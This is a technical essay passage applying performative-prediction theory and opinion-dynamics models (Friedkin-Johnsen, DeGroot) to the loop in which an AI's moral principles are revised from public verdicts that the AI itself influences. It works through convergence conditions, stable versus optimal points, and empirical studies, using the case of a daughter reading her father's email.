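| Repeated risk minimization | The next θ is whichever has the lowest average loss on D(current θ) | Each revision fits the newest verdicts as closely as possible (a revision rate of 1) |
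| Performatively stable | θ has the lowest average loss on D(θ) | No edit would fit the current verdicts better |
| Performatively optimal | θ has the lowest PR(θ) | No other principles would fit their own verdicts better than these fit theirs |

A developer tests for stability by holding the verdicts fixed and comparing different principles, but testing for optimality would require letting the verdicts change along with the principles. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the theory also assumes people respond to every model as if it were the first. A public whose answers depend on earlier deployments therefore has to be modeled differently.

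### The convergence theorem

The main theorem has three conditions, each with a constant that measures it.

- The loss is smooth, with constant β. Each observation pulls the model in some direction, and a small change in the observation or the model changes that pull by at most β times as much.
- The loss is strongly convex, with constant γ. It curves upward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ, so there is one best fit, and moving away from it costs more with every step.
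- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. If the model changes by one unit, the data shift by at most ε units. The measure of the shift is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the old data points to turn them into the new ones.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. After t rounds,

distance from the stable point ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ × distance at the start

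To see why, imagine two developers whose models are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so by smoothness their loss gradients differ by at most βεd. By strong convexity, the models that best fit the two sets of data are then at most βεd/γ apart. Each round therefore leaves the models at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. If that factor is below 1, they converge to the same model.

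With squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. In the daughter's case, ε is the influence weight λ, because when λ is 0.25, two AIs whose positions are 40 points apart produce verdicts 10 points apart. An AI that starts 40 points from the stable point is 10 points away after one full revision, 2.5 after the second and 0.6 after the third. If λ were 0.9, getting within one point would take 36 revisions.

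The estimates of λ from the experiments on moral advice, including the rough ones for regular users, are well below 1. If people move only part of the way toward the AI's judgments and the principles can change smoothly with the verdicts, the loop should settle fairly quickly.

A conversation about one dilemma can also affect verdicts on others. Suppose ten cases are so closely related that each one-point shift in the AI's position on any of them moves the verdicts on all ten by 0.1. If the AI shifts by one point on all ten, every verdict moves by a full point. Each single weight is only 0.1, but ε for the whole set is 1, which is where the guarantee ends. A developer who measures influence case by case could miss this.

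Even a loop that meets the conditions doesn't stop completely, because each panel is a sample. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) derives how much movement remains when every round uses the same number of observations. Suppose 50 fresh judges rate each case and their verdicts have a standard deviation of 25 points. By that formula, the AI's position keeps varying around the stable point with a standard deviation of about 3.7 points if λ is 0.25, and 8.1 points if λ is 0.9. A change of three or four points between versions is therefore weak evidence of whether the loop has settled. Enlarging the panels over time, or making revisions increasingly cautious, removes this noise.

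People also change their moral views for reasons unrelated to AI. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model this by letting a share α of the data come from a source that the model can't affect but that may drift. This share helps convergence by raising the threshold to γ/((1 − α)β), which is twice the usual value if half of the data are unaffected. But when the source drifts, the stable point drifts too, and retraining can only follow it. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), a lasting signal that doesn't depend on the model can make suitably regularized retraining converge even when the model's influence is strong.

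### What happens when a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues use counterexamples to show that all three conditions are needed. Their counterexample for strong convexity uses the loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the data follow the model as y = εθ. In a revision loop, θ could be how permissive the AI is and y how loudly people complain that it is too permissive. The developer revises the AI to reduce complaints, but the loss has no penalty for overcorrecting, so even a faint complaint moves the AI all the way to −1. People then complain that it is too strict, and the next revision moves it to 1. The AI keeps alternating between −1 and 1 for any positive ε, however small, even though 0 is a stable point.

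Smoothness fails when the loss has a sharp corner, such as a pass mark beyond which further improvement doesn't lower the loss. In the example, with ε at 0.25, a model that starts at 2 alternates between 2 and −2 forever.

If influence is too strong, retraining can fail to settle. With squared error and data that follow y = 1 + εθ, each retraining at ε = 1 adds 1 to θ, so there is no stable point. When ε is above 1, a stable point exists, but retraining moves away from it in ever larger steps. In the daughter's case, influence this strong would require λ to be 1 or more. When λ is exactly 1, the judges repeat the AI, so every position is stable and the loop stays wherever the developer started it.

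A developer who averages ratings meets both conditions on the loss, but one who adopts the majority view doesn't, because a single vote can then reverse the principle.

### The biased coin

The difference between stable and optimal is easiest to see in an example that Perdomo and colleagues give, a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Each toss comes with a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and

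probability of heads = 1/2 + μX + εθX

The model predicts 1/2 + θX, and the loss is squared error. Let μ and ε both be 0.2.

In the revision loop, heads means that a judge approves of reading the father's email. X is +1 if there is good evidence of a swindler and −1 if there is none. Without the AI, 70% of judges approve when there is evidence and 30% when there isn't. The AI states its own figure for how acceptable the act is, and judges shift toward that figure.

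A developer who ignored the feedback would set θ to μ, which is 0.2. But deploying that AI moves the verdicts, so the next best fit is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, then 0.248, and so on toward the stable value μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333. For cases with good evidence of a swindler, this gives:

| | θ | AI's figure | Judges who approve | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring feedback | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
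| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal AI fits the verdicts less well than the stable one, since its figure is almost 7 points too high. It still has the lower loss because squared error has two parts. One is the squared gap between the AI's figure and p, the share of judges who approve. The other is p(1 − p), the error that remains even if the AI's figure is exactly right, because individual judges disagree. This second part is largest when judges split evenly and shrinks as the split becomes more lopsided. At the stable point the gap is zero, so raising the figure slightly adds almost nothing to the squared gap, but it pushes more judges to the same side and makes their verdicts easier to predict.

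Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of lowering performative risk "learning" and "steering". Learning fits the model to the data as they are, while steering moves the data to where they are easier to fit. Moving from 0.25 to 0.333 raises the risk by 0.0069 through a worse fit to the existing verdicts, but lowers it by 0.0111 through steering. Retraining never takes this step, because each round treats the verdicts as fixed.

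For a revision loop, though, the most important number is the original 70% who would approve without the AI's influence, and neither definition includes it. Principles are stable if they fit the verdicts they helped to produce, and optimal if no alternative would be a better fit for the verdicts it helped to produce. At the stable point, 5 in every 100 judges approve only because of the AI, and the optimal AI would raise that to almost 7.

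This matters because stability is easy to check. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's test is to collect data under current conditions, find the best fit, and see whether the deployed model does just as well. The AI in the example would pass, because its figure is 75% and 75% of judges approve. The developer could report that the public agrees with the principles, and nothing in the verdicts would contradict it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Optimality is much harder to check, since the developer generally can't tell from verdicts under one set of principles what people would say under another.

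### How far apart the two points can be

Perdomo and colleagues also prove a limit on the distance between any stable point and any optimum:

distance ≤ 2Lε/γ

Here L is the most the loss can change when an observation changes by one unit. The loss must be strongly convex and the distribution map must be ε-sensitive. For the coin, the limit on the distance is 0.4, and the actual distance is 0.083.

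The limit can be too loose to be useful. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a problem in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk. The data follow the model as z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The first term rewards strong positions that the data echo, and the second penalizes extreme ones. If β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and θ is between −1 and 1, each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ approaches 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0 and lowest at the two extremes. Each retraining therefore improves the fit to the latest data but raises the performative risk. The limit on the distance is 1.5 here, although no position is more than 1 away from the stable point.

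Kabra and Patel found that the gap between the stable point and the optimal one depends on how the model changes the data. If the model shifts the average but not the spread, the stable point is also optimal under squared error. If it also changes the spread, retraining ends at a risk higher than necessary by the fraction σ²/(1 − μ)², where μ is the rate at which the model shifts the average and σ is the rate at which it shifts the spread. With μ at 0.25 and σ at 0.3, the excess risk is 16%.

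This explains why the coin and the father's email behave differently. When every judge moves a quarter of the way toward the AI on a 100-point scale, the judges disagree with one another by the same amount whatever the AI's position, so the stable and optimal positions are the same. With yes-or-no verdicts, the amount of disagreement depends on the average verdict, so the two positions differ.

In a revision loop, ending up far from the optimum may be fortunate, though computer scientists usually treat it as a failure of retraining. In both the coin example and the one by Miller and colleagues, the optimum is a more extreme position, which has a lower loss because people follow it. Ordinary revision doesn't search for the optimum, but developers should be wary of training methods that do.

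### People who react against the AI

Some people may move away from the AI's position, as participants who read absurd reasons did in the study by Landes and colleagues. For those participants, λ was about −0.1, assuming the AI's position was at the selfish end of the scale. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls such loops self-negating. In one example, a hospital's model predicts that a patient will soon be readmitted, so the staff arrange extra care and the patient stays well.

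If the judges react mildly against the AI, it still settles on their own view, but it overshoots along the way. Suppose the judges' own view is 40, the AI starts at 80 and λ is −0.5. The judges answer 20, and a full revision moves the AI there. The next panel reacts against 20 by answering 50, and the AI then goes to 50, 35 and 42.5, overshooting less each time. At λ = −1, the AI alternates between 80 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation of credit scoring, in which loan applicants altered their financial details to look less risky. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and oscillated when they reacted strongly.

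Smaller revisions help the loop settle. If the developer closes only half of the gap each time, the AI in the last example goes from 80 to 40 in one revision, and any revision rate between 0 and 1 would get it there eventually. A public that reacts strongly against the AI may look indecisive, but in that case a developer who closes the whole gap after each panel is partly responsible for the swings.

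Caution doesn't help as much if people react abruptly. In another example by Perdomo and colleagues, all outcomes are 1 if the model's prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, like a public that opposes the AI as soon as it takes a side. Retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0. No stable point exists, because the curve jumps over the diagonal. Moving only halfway to the new value at each revision shrinks the swings, but the prediction still ends up alternating between about one third and two thirds.

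The swings fade if the developer fits each revision to all the verdicts so far instead of only the newest. The positions in this example then run 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for any "no-regret" method, meaning one whose average loss over many rounds ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If the developer picks at random among the models such a method produces, the mixture is stable however people respond, but the newest model on its own may still be unstable.

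### A test with people who had a model's help

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, came close to testing such a loop on people. They considered a company that trains a model on its experts' decisions, such as doctors' diagnoses, gives the experts the model's suggestions, and then trains the next model on their new decisions. Quality rises with each model if the experts improve on the suggestions, and falls if the suggestions mislead them, until it levels off. It can level off at several stable points of different quality, and the company can't tell which one it has reached because it sees only how well the model agrees with its experts.

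The experiment used knapsack problems, in which people choose from 18 items to pack the most value without exceeding a weight limit. These problems are hard, but a computer can find the right answer. The analysis covers 1,289 of the 1,408 people in the UK who completed the study. Each solved ten problems, some without help and others with suggestions from one of six models.

| | Share of the best possible value |
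|---|---|
| People without a model | 90.9% |
| Weakest model alone | 72% |
| People with the weakest model | 89.4% |
| Best model alone | 92% |
| People with the best model | 92.6% |

The models differed by 20 percentage points, but the people they helped differed by only about 3. This matters for the theorem because it implies an average ε of about 0.16, well below 1. People did not significantly improve on the best model, so Sühr and colleagues concluded that a loop starting anywhere in this range would settle near 92%. Participants sometimes submitted a worse solution than the model's suggestion, even though the screen showed the value of both.

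The researchers did not run a loop. They trained all six models on correct solutions, not on the participants' answers, and inferred the later rounds from a single round. They acknowledge that models trained on people's answers might have led somewhere else. The larger difference from moral cases is that the best packing was known, so anyone could check that 92% fell short of it. A loop that revises moral principles could settle at a poor answer without anyone being able to measure the shortfall, because nobody can look up how permissible it is to read the father's email.

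### Do written principles meet the conditions?

The theorem assumes that the developer can choose any point between two models, but a committee writing principles chooses among a few wordings. Suppose only two wordings are available for the daughter's case. A strict one would put the AI at 25 and a permissive one would put it at 60. The judges' own view is 40, which is closer to 25, so a panel the AI hadn't influenced would favor the strict wording.

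Suppose the permissive wording is already in force and λ is 0.25. The judges answer 45, which is 15 points from the permissive wording and 20 from the strict one, so the committee keeps the permissive text. If it had started with the strict text, the judges would have answered about 36, and it would have kept that one. Both wordings are stable, so the committee keeps whichever one it starts with. The judges respond smoothly and weakly, as the theorem requires, and the single stable point disappears only because there is no wording between the two.

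Committees also tend not to revise a text over small disagreements. If λ is 0.25 and the committee acts only on gaps of at least 10 points, the AI can settle anywhere between about 27 and 53, because its influence hides a quarter of the true gap. If λ is 0.5, the range widens to between 20 and 60. A loop like this settles easily, but we learn little from that about what people think.

The public's response may not be smooth either. A small edit to an AI's principles can turn an answer into a refusal, and people who get a refusal never hear the argument that might have moved them. Such jumps are well documented in other fields. Farina and Perdomo cite public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. In a companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal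 Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo call the assumption of weak and smooth influence "patently false in practice". They mean predictive models in general. The experiments on moral advice do suggest that influence is weak on average, but they didn't test whether people's verdicts change smoothly as an AI's principles change.

Without such assumptions, the loop can take a very long time to settle. The companion paper gives a method that always finds a stable mixture. The number of deployments it needs grows roughly with d × log(1/δ), where d is the number of adjustable quantities in the model and δ is the permitted error. When δ is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. For principles with 50 independent provisions and an error of 0.01, the method would need around 230 deployments, ignoring constants, which would take 23 years at ten deployments a year.

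## Finding the endpoint when judges keep a view of their own

A loop can settle quickly and still reach the wrong endpoint. The endpoint depends first on how the AI affects people's own views. In the mildest case, it doesn't change them. A panelist who has talked with the AI gives a verdict closer to its position, but her own view of the father's email is still 40, and she starts every later panel with that same view.

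Her verdict follows from the definition of the influence weight:

v = (1 − λ)s + λa

If the developer closes the whole gap at each revision, this verdict becomes the AI's next position. Subtracting s from both sides gives

next a − s = λ(a − s)

so every round multiplies the AI's distance from the own view by λ. With s = 40, a = 80 and λ = 0.3, the AI's position runs 80, 52, 43.6, 41.1 and so on toward 40. Smaller revisions only slow this down. If the developer closes half of the gap each time, the positions run 80, 66, 56.9, 51, and they still approach 40.

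The influence of the AI's starting position fades because the judges add their own view in every round, while the starting position entered only once. The judges' view makes up 70% of the AI's position after one round, 91% after two, and 97% after three.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed this kind of model in 1990 for groups of people who influence one another, and sociologists have used it since. In the model, as *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, describes it, each person has a private innate opinion that never changes and an expressed opinion that mixes the innate one with what others express. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) restates a result that the expressed opinions converge if everyone can influence everyone else at least indirectly and at least one person holds on to an innate opinion. Each final opinion is a weighted average of the innate ones. In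 a revision loop, the AI is a group member with no innate opinion, because the developer sets its position to whatever the others expressed, so its starting position has zero weight in the result.

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports simulations of groups of language models, which slightly distort opinions when they put them into words. In groups that weren't anchored to their innate opinions, the distortion compounded into a confident but wrong consensus, while groups that kept returning to their initial views stayed close to what the theory predicts.

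### When the AI's influence is strong

Moritz Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proves a similar result for many cases at once and for much stronger influence. It helps to count everything from the neutral midpoint of the scale, 50, so that an own view of 40 becomes a lean of −10 and an AI at 80 has a lean of +30. Hardt assumes that the average verdict is

v = αs + βa

Here s is the stable signal, the part of people's responses that does not depend on the deployed model, and α is its strength. The strength of the AI's influence is β. With squared error and full revision, the AI's next position equals this verdict, and if β is below 1 the loop settles at

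a = α/(1 − β) × s

To prove this, we subtract the stable point from both sides of the update. The signal cancels because it is the same in every round, leaving the AI's distance from the stable point, which each round multiplies by β. In the daughter's case the judges average, so α is 1 − λ and β is λ. The fraction therefore equals 1, and the AI ends up exactly at the judges' own view.

Plain retraining doesn't settle when β is 1 or more, but adding a penalty on strong positions, called regularization, can make it settle. If the penalty δa² is added to the error, each revision lands at (αs + βa)/(1 + δ), so the distance from the stable point shrinks whenever β is less than 1 + δ. Hardt suggests δ = 2β, which always meets this condition. For example, if α = 1, β = 1.5 and people's own lean s is +10, then δ = 3 and the AI settles at +4.

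Normalization needs no penalty. The AI's leans on all cases can be represented as an arrow with one coordinate per case, and people's own leans as another arrow. After each revision, the developer rescales the AI's arrow to length 1, keeping only its direction. The next arrow is α times the people's arrow plus β times the current one, so it points between the two, and the angle between the AI's arrow and the people's arrow narrows. Hardt proves that each round multiplies the tangent of half this angle by at most β/(α + β). If the AI's influence β is nine times as strong as the signal α, an arrow that starts at a right angle to people's own leans comes within 14 degrees of them after 20 rounds. The only exception is an arrow that starts in exactly the opposite direction, which never turns.

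Both methods recover the signal's direction but not its size. If people object twice as strongly to reading the father's email as to opening his phone bill, the AI's principles will keep that ratio but may give both objections less than half their real strength. Hardt concludes that the ranking of alternatives is preserved but not the absolute numbers, though the signal can be calculated from successive versions of a model. A penalty can even distort a loop that would have been exact without one. With λ = 0.3 and δ = 0.6, the AI in the daughter's case settles at 44.6 instead of 40.

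These guarantees require verdicts to respond linearly to the AI, at least after a transformation such as taking the log-odds of approval. Otherwise, as Farina and Perdomo point out, strong influence can leave no stable model. Convergence may also be too slow to help, since 20 rounds would take two decades for a developer that revises its principles once a year.

### Advice that adds to a view

If judges average their own view with the AI's, advice that agrees with them changes nothing. A judge at 60 who gets advice of 60 stays at 60. But agreement often makes people surer of themselves, and then the AI's lean adds to their own.

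Suppose the father once gave his daughter the password, and the judges' own view of her reading his email is now 60, a lean of +10. Let α be 1, so they keep their whole lean, and let β be 0.3. Even an AI that starts at their own view moves them to 63. The developer revises the AI to 63, the next panel answers 63.9, and the loop settles at a lean of 10/0.7, or +14.3, which is stronger than anyone's view at the start. At β = 0.5, the loop would double the original lean.

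The same arithmetic turns the 40 in the original case into 35.7. If the principles require the AI to refuse anything the public rates below 38, it would help the daughter under people's own view and refuse under the exaggerated one. So an error in size can change what the AI does even when the ranking of cases stays the same.

The AI can also exaggerate a bias in the judgments it learns from. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 50 people look briefly at groups of 12 faces and judge whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people gave that answer 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers gave it 65% of the time. New participants then judged faces, saw this network's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer in 33% of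 the trials where the network disagreed with them, compared with 4% when they had no adviser, so the λ of 0.3 used here is plausible for this kind of task.

The network exaggerated the human bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it reproduced the 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, since the bias was the only pattern to learn. Moral verdicts on hard cases are also noisy, and a developer who turns a 53% majority into a flat rule exaggerates it in the same way, while one who averages the ratings does not.

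### When influence is uneven

Influence that varies from case to case can distort even the direction. Hardt shows that each case then has its own stable point, which is s/(1 − β) if people keep their whole lean. Suppose people lean +10 toward one act and +8 toward another, and β is 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The AI settles at +11.1 for the first and +16 for the second, so it favors the act that people liked less.

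If judges average, this doesn't happen as long as the developer sets the AI's position separately for each case, because each one returns to its own s. It does happen when one principle covers several kinds of case. The principle about protecting vulnerable relatives might also apply to a son who hides his mother's car keys. Say that people's own views are 40 on the email and 70 on the keys, that λ is 0.1 and 0.5, and that the AI takes one position on both, equal to the average verdict. Then it settles at

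a = (0.9 × 40 + 0.5 × 70) / (0.9 + 0.5) = 50.7

and not at 55, the plain average. Each own view counts in proportion to 1 − λ, the share of it that reaches the verdict.

The formula works for people as well as for cases, and oddly, it gives less weight to the people who listen to the AI most. Suppose half of a panel uses the AI daily, with an own view of 60 and a λ of 0.5, and the other half rarely uses it, with an own view of 20 and a λ of 0.1. The AI settles at 34.3, below the panel's average own view of 40, because the daily users make up half of the panel but have only 36% of the weight. The AI therefore ends up further from the daily users' own view than from that of the other half.

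It remains unclear how uneven the influence is. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, each chatbot strengthened the moral inclination it argued for and barely changed the other. An AI that always reasons from consequences may therefore sway people most when they are weighing consequences. Tamura and colleagues expected different rates of reversal in the two trolley cases but found no significant difference. The strongest hint of unevenness is still in Wolff's dissertation, where altruistic advice had more influence than selfish advice, which suggests that λ depends on which side of a judge's own view the AI is on.

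### When the developer fixes part of the position

A developer may decide that part of the AI's position is not open to revision. It may have legal, commercial or safety reasons, and OpenAI's reviewers did reject some of the changes that came out of the panel's answers. Let f be the position the developer wants whatever the verdicts say, and κ the developer weight. The AI's next position is

a = κf + (1 − κ)v

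The verdict's distance from the own view is still λ(a − s). Subtracting s from both sides therefore gives, at the endpoint,

a − s = κ(f − s) + (1 − κ)λ(a − s)

and solving for a − s gives

a − s = κ(f − s) / (1 − (1 − κ)λ)

In the daughter's case, with κ at 0.5, f at 80 and λ at 0.3 as before, the numerator is 20 and the denominator is 0.85. The AI therefore settles 23.5 points above the judges' own view, at 63.5, and the verdicts settle 7.1 points above it, at about 47. If the AI starts at 80, its position moves to 66, then 63.9, then 63.6. The loop looks settled after two revisions, but the bias remains, and further panels will not remove it.

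The developer knows that it has imposed a compromise but will underestimate its size. It sees the AI at 63.5 and the public at 47, a gap of 16.5 points, but the gap between the AI and people's own view is 23.5 points.

| Developer weight κ | Influence weight λ | AI settles at | Verdicts settle at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 45.5 | 41.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 48.7 | 45.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61.1 | 58.9 |
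| 0.5 | 0.3 | 63.5 | 47.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 68.6 | 57.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 76.4 | 72.7 |

A developer weight of 0.1 is nearly harmless if the AI has little influence on the judges. If λ is 0.9, the same weight moves the verdicts almost halfway to the developer's position, because the judges pass most of the developer's influence back to the AI in every round.

A fixed part can also arise without anyone choosing it, because training leaves models with leanings. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts while keeping the original meaning. The models still shifted the opinions the posts expressed. One of Google's small models, gemma-3-12b-it, made posts more favorable to their subject on every topic except atheism.

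Tsirtsis and colleagues then added such an AI to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. It edits what people write to one another and pulls each opinion toward its own neutral point, so it acts as an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion. The resulting shift is permanent, as in the formula above, but it can be much larger because people pass the edited opinions on. Suppose everyone gives their innate opinion a weight of 0.3, influence between people is balanced, and the AI moves each post a fifth of the way to its neutral point. The lasting shift in the average opinion is then 1.6 times the shift from a single round of editing. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom let the AI edit their posts, it was up to 8.9 times as large. In the daughter's case, where the judges hear only from the AI, repetition enlarges the bias by only 18%. Real panelists also read and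 talk to each other, so the formula for κ probably gives too low a figure.

A single instruction can create the leaning. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a feature of the social network X in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, explains posts. On abortion, Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. Most of the difference came from one of four guidelines, which called for "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, the difference was not statistically significant.

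### Does moral judgment have a stable signal?

The AI's influence wears off only if people have a view of their own to return to. The best evidence that they do comes from surveys in which the same people answer the same questions years apart. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, compared two explanations of why answers change. Either people have a fixed baseline and each answer departs from it temporarily, or their changes last and later answers build on them. If changes last, answers from neighboring interviews should be more alike than answers from the first and last.

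They fitted both models to 536 sets of answers from the General Social Survey, which interviewed US adults three times, about two years apart. The fixed-baseline model did better in 71% of the sets and the lasting-change model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. On civil liberties and gender, where many questions are moral ones, the fixed-baseline model did better in 86% and 89% of the sets respectively. These results show that ordinary life seldom changes such views for long. But the panels ran between 2006 and 2014, so they don't measure the effect of years of conversation with one adviser.

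A recent experiment with real money is also consistent with people having views of their own that advice doesn't easily change. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants divided a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity after chatting with an AI, chatting with another participant, or getting no advice. Neither kind of advice changed the average split. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an adviser who encourages some people to give and others to keep the money could leave the average unchanged.

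However, people contradict themselves on hard moral cases within days. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas and asked them twice, about a week apart, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. Nearly half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed from one side of the scale to the other. Few of these changes seem to have come from reasoning. They generally didn't last until a third round a week later, and only about 17% of them came from people who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong see this as a problem for reflective equilibrium, because no set of principles can fit conflicting judgments about the same act.

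But a fixed baseline with random noise would produce changes that don't last. The two rounds of ratings had a correlation of 0.66. Under the baseline model, about two thirds of the variation in answers therefore comes from differences between people's baselines and one third from noise. Most of that noise cancels out in a panel's average.

The signal seems weakest where a revision loop most needs it. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. Individuals repeated their usual choice at least 99% of the time when almost everyone favored the same patient, but 86% to 88% of the time when the choice divided people. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed 404 people through at least three sessions and found that some also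 changed how they decided. Many came to rely more on the one factor they cared about most, such as the years of life a patient would gain. They may have been tired, or they may have been working out what they thought. If they were working it out, their own view is partly a product of the questioning, and it isn't obvious whether the first answer or the last should count as s.

A judge who has no view and adopts the AI's has a λ of 1, and so has no weight in the endpoint. The AI then settles on the views of the judges who do have their own, even if they are a small minority. If no judge has a view and the developer has fixed part of the position, the AI ends up exactly at f, however small κ is.

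Slow changes in people's own views are less of a problem. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence that attitudes change after major life transitions, which short panels can miss. Hardt proves that the effect of the AI's starting position still disappears when the signal drifts. But the AI's influence makes the loop slower to follow changes in people's views. If people's own view rises by 2 points between revisions, an AI that nobody listened to would trail it by 2 points. At λ = 0.3 the AI trails by 2.9 points, and at λ = 0.9 by 20, so a public that relies heavily on the AI would slow its own moral change.

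On most questions, then, the average of a large panel probably contains a stable signal, at least over a few years and without an AI. Whether conversations with the AI leave that signal intact is more doubtful. Glickman and Sharot had participants judge each set of faces before seeing the network's answer for that set. These first answers were "more sad" 49.9% of the time before the network was introduced, and 61% of the time by the last block of trials with it.

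## Finding the endpoint when the judges' own views move

If moral views shift as judgments of faces did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, a panelist who has talked with the AI about the father's email may not return to 40 before the next panel meets. If she starts each round where the last one left her, the AI's starting position can have a permanent influence.

Suppose again that the judges' own view is 40, the AI is at 80 and λ is 0.3. After talking with the AI, the judges answer 52, and this time 52 also becomes their own view. The developer then moves the AI all the way to 52. The AI and the judges now agree, so every later panel answers 52.

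The AI's starting position has a 30% weight in that number, since 52 is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80. That weight shrank every round when the judges kept a fixed view of their own, but here it stays at 30%. The first panel answers 52 in both cases, so the developer can't use it to tell which one applies. The second panel answers 43.6 if people have returned to their own view and 52 if they haven't.

### Why slower revision makes it worse

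To find the endpoint for any revision rate, let g be the gap a − s between the AI's position and people's own view. In each round, people move λg toward the AI. Their verdict is their new own view, which is (1 − λ)g away from the AI, and the developer closes a share ρ of that distance:

next s = s + λg

next a = a − ρ(1 − λ)g

next g = (1 − ρ)(1 − λ)g

The gap shrinks by the same factor each time, so the distances that people move form a geometric series. Adding them up gives the endpoint, where s₀ and a₀ are the starting values:

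endpoint = s₀ + λ(a₀ − s₀) / (1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − λ))

With full revision, the denominator is 1 and the endpoint is 52. If the developer closes only half the gap each time, the denominator is 0.65 and the endpoint is 58.5. In the second case, the AI's position moves from 80 to 66, 61.1, and then 59.4, while people's own view moves from 40 to 52, 56.2, and then 57.7.

| Influence weight λ | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.1 |
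|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.0 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 61.1 |
| 0.3 | 52.0 | 58.5 | 65.3 | 72.4 |
| 0.6 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 74.3 | 77.5 |

The revision rate always affects how soon the loop settles, but it affects where the loop settles only when the judges' own views move. A slowly revised AI stays near 80 for longer, so people have more time to move toward it. Even a weak influence of 0.1 takes them more than halfway to 80 if the developer closes a tenth of the gap at each revision. This complicates the natural remedy for a loop that overshoots, which is to make smaller revisions.

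Revising less often has the same effect. If the developer closes the whole gap but waits for two rounds of conversations first, people's views reach 60.4 before anyone asks for them.

### Averaging opinions without an anchor

The statistician Morris DeGroot described this kind of process in 1974. In his model, each member of a group repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of everyone's current opinions. The weights never change, and unlike in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, nobody has an innate opinion to return to. If everyone can influence everyone else at least indirectly, and the group doesn't fall into a cycle, all opinions converge on a weighted average of the initial ones. A member's initial opinion counts for more in that average if others give her a lot of weight, especially others whose own initial opinions count for a lot.

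The loop is then a DeGroot group with two members. In each round, people move a fraction λ of the way toward the AI's view, and revision moves the AI a fraction ρ(1 − λ) of the way toward the view people held before the round. The AI's starting view has a weight of λ / (λ + ρ(1 − λ)) in the final agreement. With λ = 0.3 and full revision (ρ = 1), people move 30% of the way and the AI moves 70%, so the AI's weight is 30%. With half revision (ρ = 0.5), the AI moves 35% of the way, and its weight rises to 0.30/0.65, or about 46%.

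If one member of a DeGroot group never moves, everyone else ends up agreeing with that member. A developer weight has the same effect when people's own views can move. When those views were fixed, a developer weight κ of 0.1 and a preferred position of 80 left the verdicts at 41.6, but when they move, any κ above zero eventually takes people to 80, because the loop can settle only where people, the AI and the developer's position all agree. This may take many rounds. With κ at 0.1 and λ at 0.3, each round after the first removes κλ, or 3%, of the remaining distance, so people at 52 need about 23 more rounds to get halfway to 80.

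Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about speed. They extend DeGroot's model with an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds an average back to them. Each person starts with a noisy private estimate of some unknown number, and the best the group can do is end up at the plain average of these estimates. Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether the AI's designer can weight people's beliefs so that the group gets closer to that average, without knowing exactly who listens to whom. A range of weightings works if the AI updates slowly enough, but none does if it updates too fast, because the AI then trains on beliefs it has already shaped, and those beliefs give the majority group too much weight.

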